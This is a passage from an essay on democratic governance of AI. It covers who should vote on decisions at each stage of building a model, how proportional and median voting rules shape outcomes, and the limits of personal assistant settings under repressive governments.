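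If an assistant inferred a woman's politics from old conversations and named a party, a court would have much less to examine. If she asks for the best case for one party, she should get it. But how an assistant treats parties by default concerns everyone, because a bias too slight for any user to notice could decide a close election over millions of conversations.

### Who would vote on a model

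If some matters need a common rule, somebody has to make it. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) applies social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, to the stages of building an AI system and proposes ways of deciding collectively at six of them. The paper uses "stakeholders" to mean everyone affected, which can include the whole public, but leaves open who that is in any particular case. The last column of the table lists the people each decision would most plausibly concern.

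| Decision | Proposed method | Likely electorate |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to allow a use, and on what conditions | Vote on which tests the system must pass; take the median of the proposed pass marks | People subject to that use, such as job applicants and employers |
| Which data to train on | Each voter divides the total among types of data, and a rule combines the divisions | People whose data it is, and everyone who will use the model |
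| How to label examples | Annotators vote, or the developer keeps the full spread of their answers | Workers whom the company has hired |
| Which model design to use | Vote among designs that can do the job, perhaps with vetoes for minorities | Anyone whom the energy use and other side effects reach |
| Which principles to train in | Vote on a list of principles | Everyone who will use the model |
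| Which sources and principles guide the finished system | Agree on them in advance, since nobody can vote on each answer | Users of that version, and people its answers affect |

For choosing principles, Bachmann and colleagues suggest *multi-winner* voting, which selects several options at once and can give minorities a share. If a 60% majority and a 40% minority disagree about every principle, separate majority votes on ten principles would give the minority none of its preferred principles, while a proportional method would give it about four. In *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, Caputo (2024) criticizes Anthropic's experiment with a publicly written constitution for a model because it selected principles by majority vote, although substantial minorities disagreed. The participants were about 1,000 Americans, so even a proportional method would have given no weight to the views of a user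 in Kenya.

The choice of voters can matter as much as the method of combining their votes. Suppose five people decide how large a gap between men's and women's rejection rates to accept in software that filters job applications. They propose 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 percentage points, so the median is 3. If the last person exaggerates and proposes 100, the median is still 3, while the average rises from 6 to 22. Bachmann and colleagues recommend medians for this reason. But if four more job applicants join the vote and each proposes 1, the median falls to 1, so whoever chooses the voters can still change the result.

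The size of the electorate also depends on the stage. The parliaments of Estonia and Finland could each decide which sources and instructions to give the AI in their own schools. But versions built on the same model share its design and training data. Estonia's parliament couldn't choose those without also choosing for Brazilians, and in a vote of all users worldwide, Estonians would have little influence. Representatives of several peoples could negotiate over the shared parts, as in a demoicracy, but no body exists for this.

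Bachmann and colleagues directly reject the idea that individual choice over data is enough. European data protection law often lets a person decide whether to hand over her own data, but Bachmann and colleagues also want the people affected to decide together which kinds of data a system may use. One person's data can reveal something about her family too, as with the Māori recordings.

People may need to agree on less than these votes assume. Caputo draws on another of Sunstein's ideas, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people accept the same decision for different reasons. A Catholic grandmother and a secular nurse might both want the fifteen-year-old to know where to find a doctor, though they would never agree on a principle about contraception. Caputo suggests using a language model to turn each principle into concrete cases, then asking people to judge the cases and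 looking for ones where supporters of rival principles agree. Nobody had tested this when he proposed it, and he accepts that some disputes are about the principles themselves.

### Where nobody can vote

A vote on an AI system means little where people can't speak and organise freely. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that campaign groups, civil society organisations or regulators could represent the public on technical matters. But where the government licenses the groups and appoints the regulators, they would mostly represent the government instead.

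In a state where residents have no say in official values, a personal setting may be the only check on those values. If a ministry offered residents an assistant with a political line, as the United Arab Emirates reportedly wanted, a personal setting would at least let a resident hear a different viewpoint. She would not be bypassing a collective decision, because the residents never made one.

But this check is fragile, because the government can order the company to remove the setting. Like a label on Sámi accounts, the setting may also expose the people who use it, and Gârbacea warns that software can work out someone's political views even from preferences that seem innocuous. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* treats informed consent that users can withdraw as a precondition for profiling their values, but withdrawing consent does little to protect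 them once the police have a copy of the profile. A request that applies to one conversation and that the company doesn't store would be safer.

Even a personal setting that works perfectly doesn't give anyone self-government. The economist Timur Kuran argued in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) that people under repressive governments hide their opinions, so each may think she is almost alone even when most of her neighbours agree with her. An assistant could privately tell a million people the same thing about their ruler, and none of them would learn what the others thought. They could learn it from a free election or a large demonstration.

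A company might want to give personal settings more weight where citizens have no vote, but then it would have to rank governments. It could avoid this by letting adults everywhere ask for a viewpoint other than the default, subject only to rules that protect other people. Estonia's parliament would lose little, because it could still legislate against harm and decide what schools teach. In the Emirates, this policy could conflict with the cybercrime law, and the company would then have to choose whether to obey the law, mark what it had left out, or withdraw the product.
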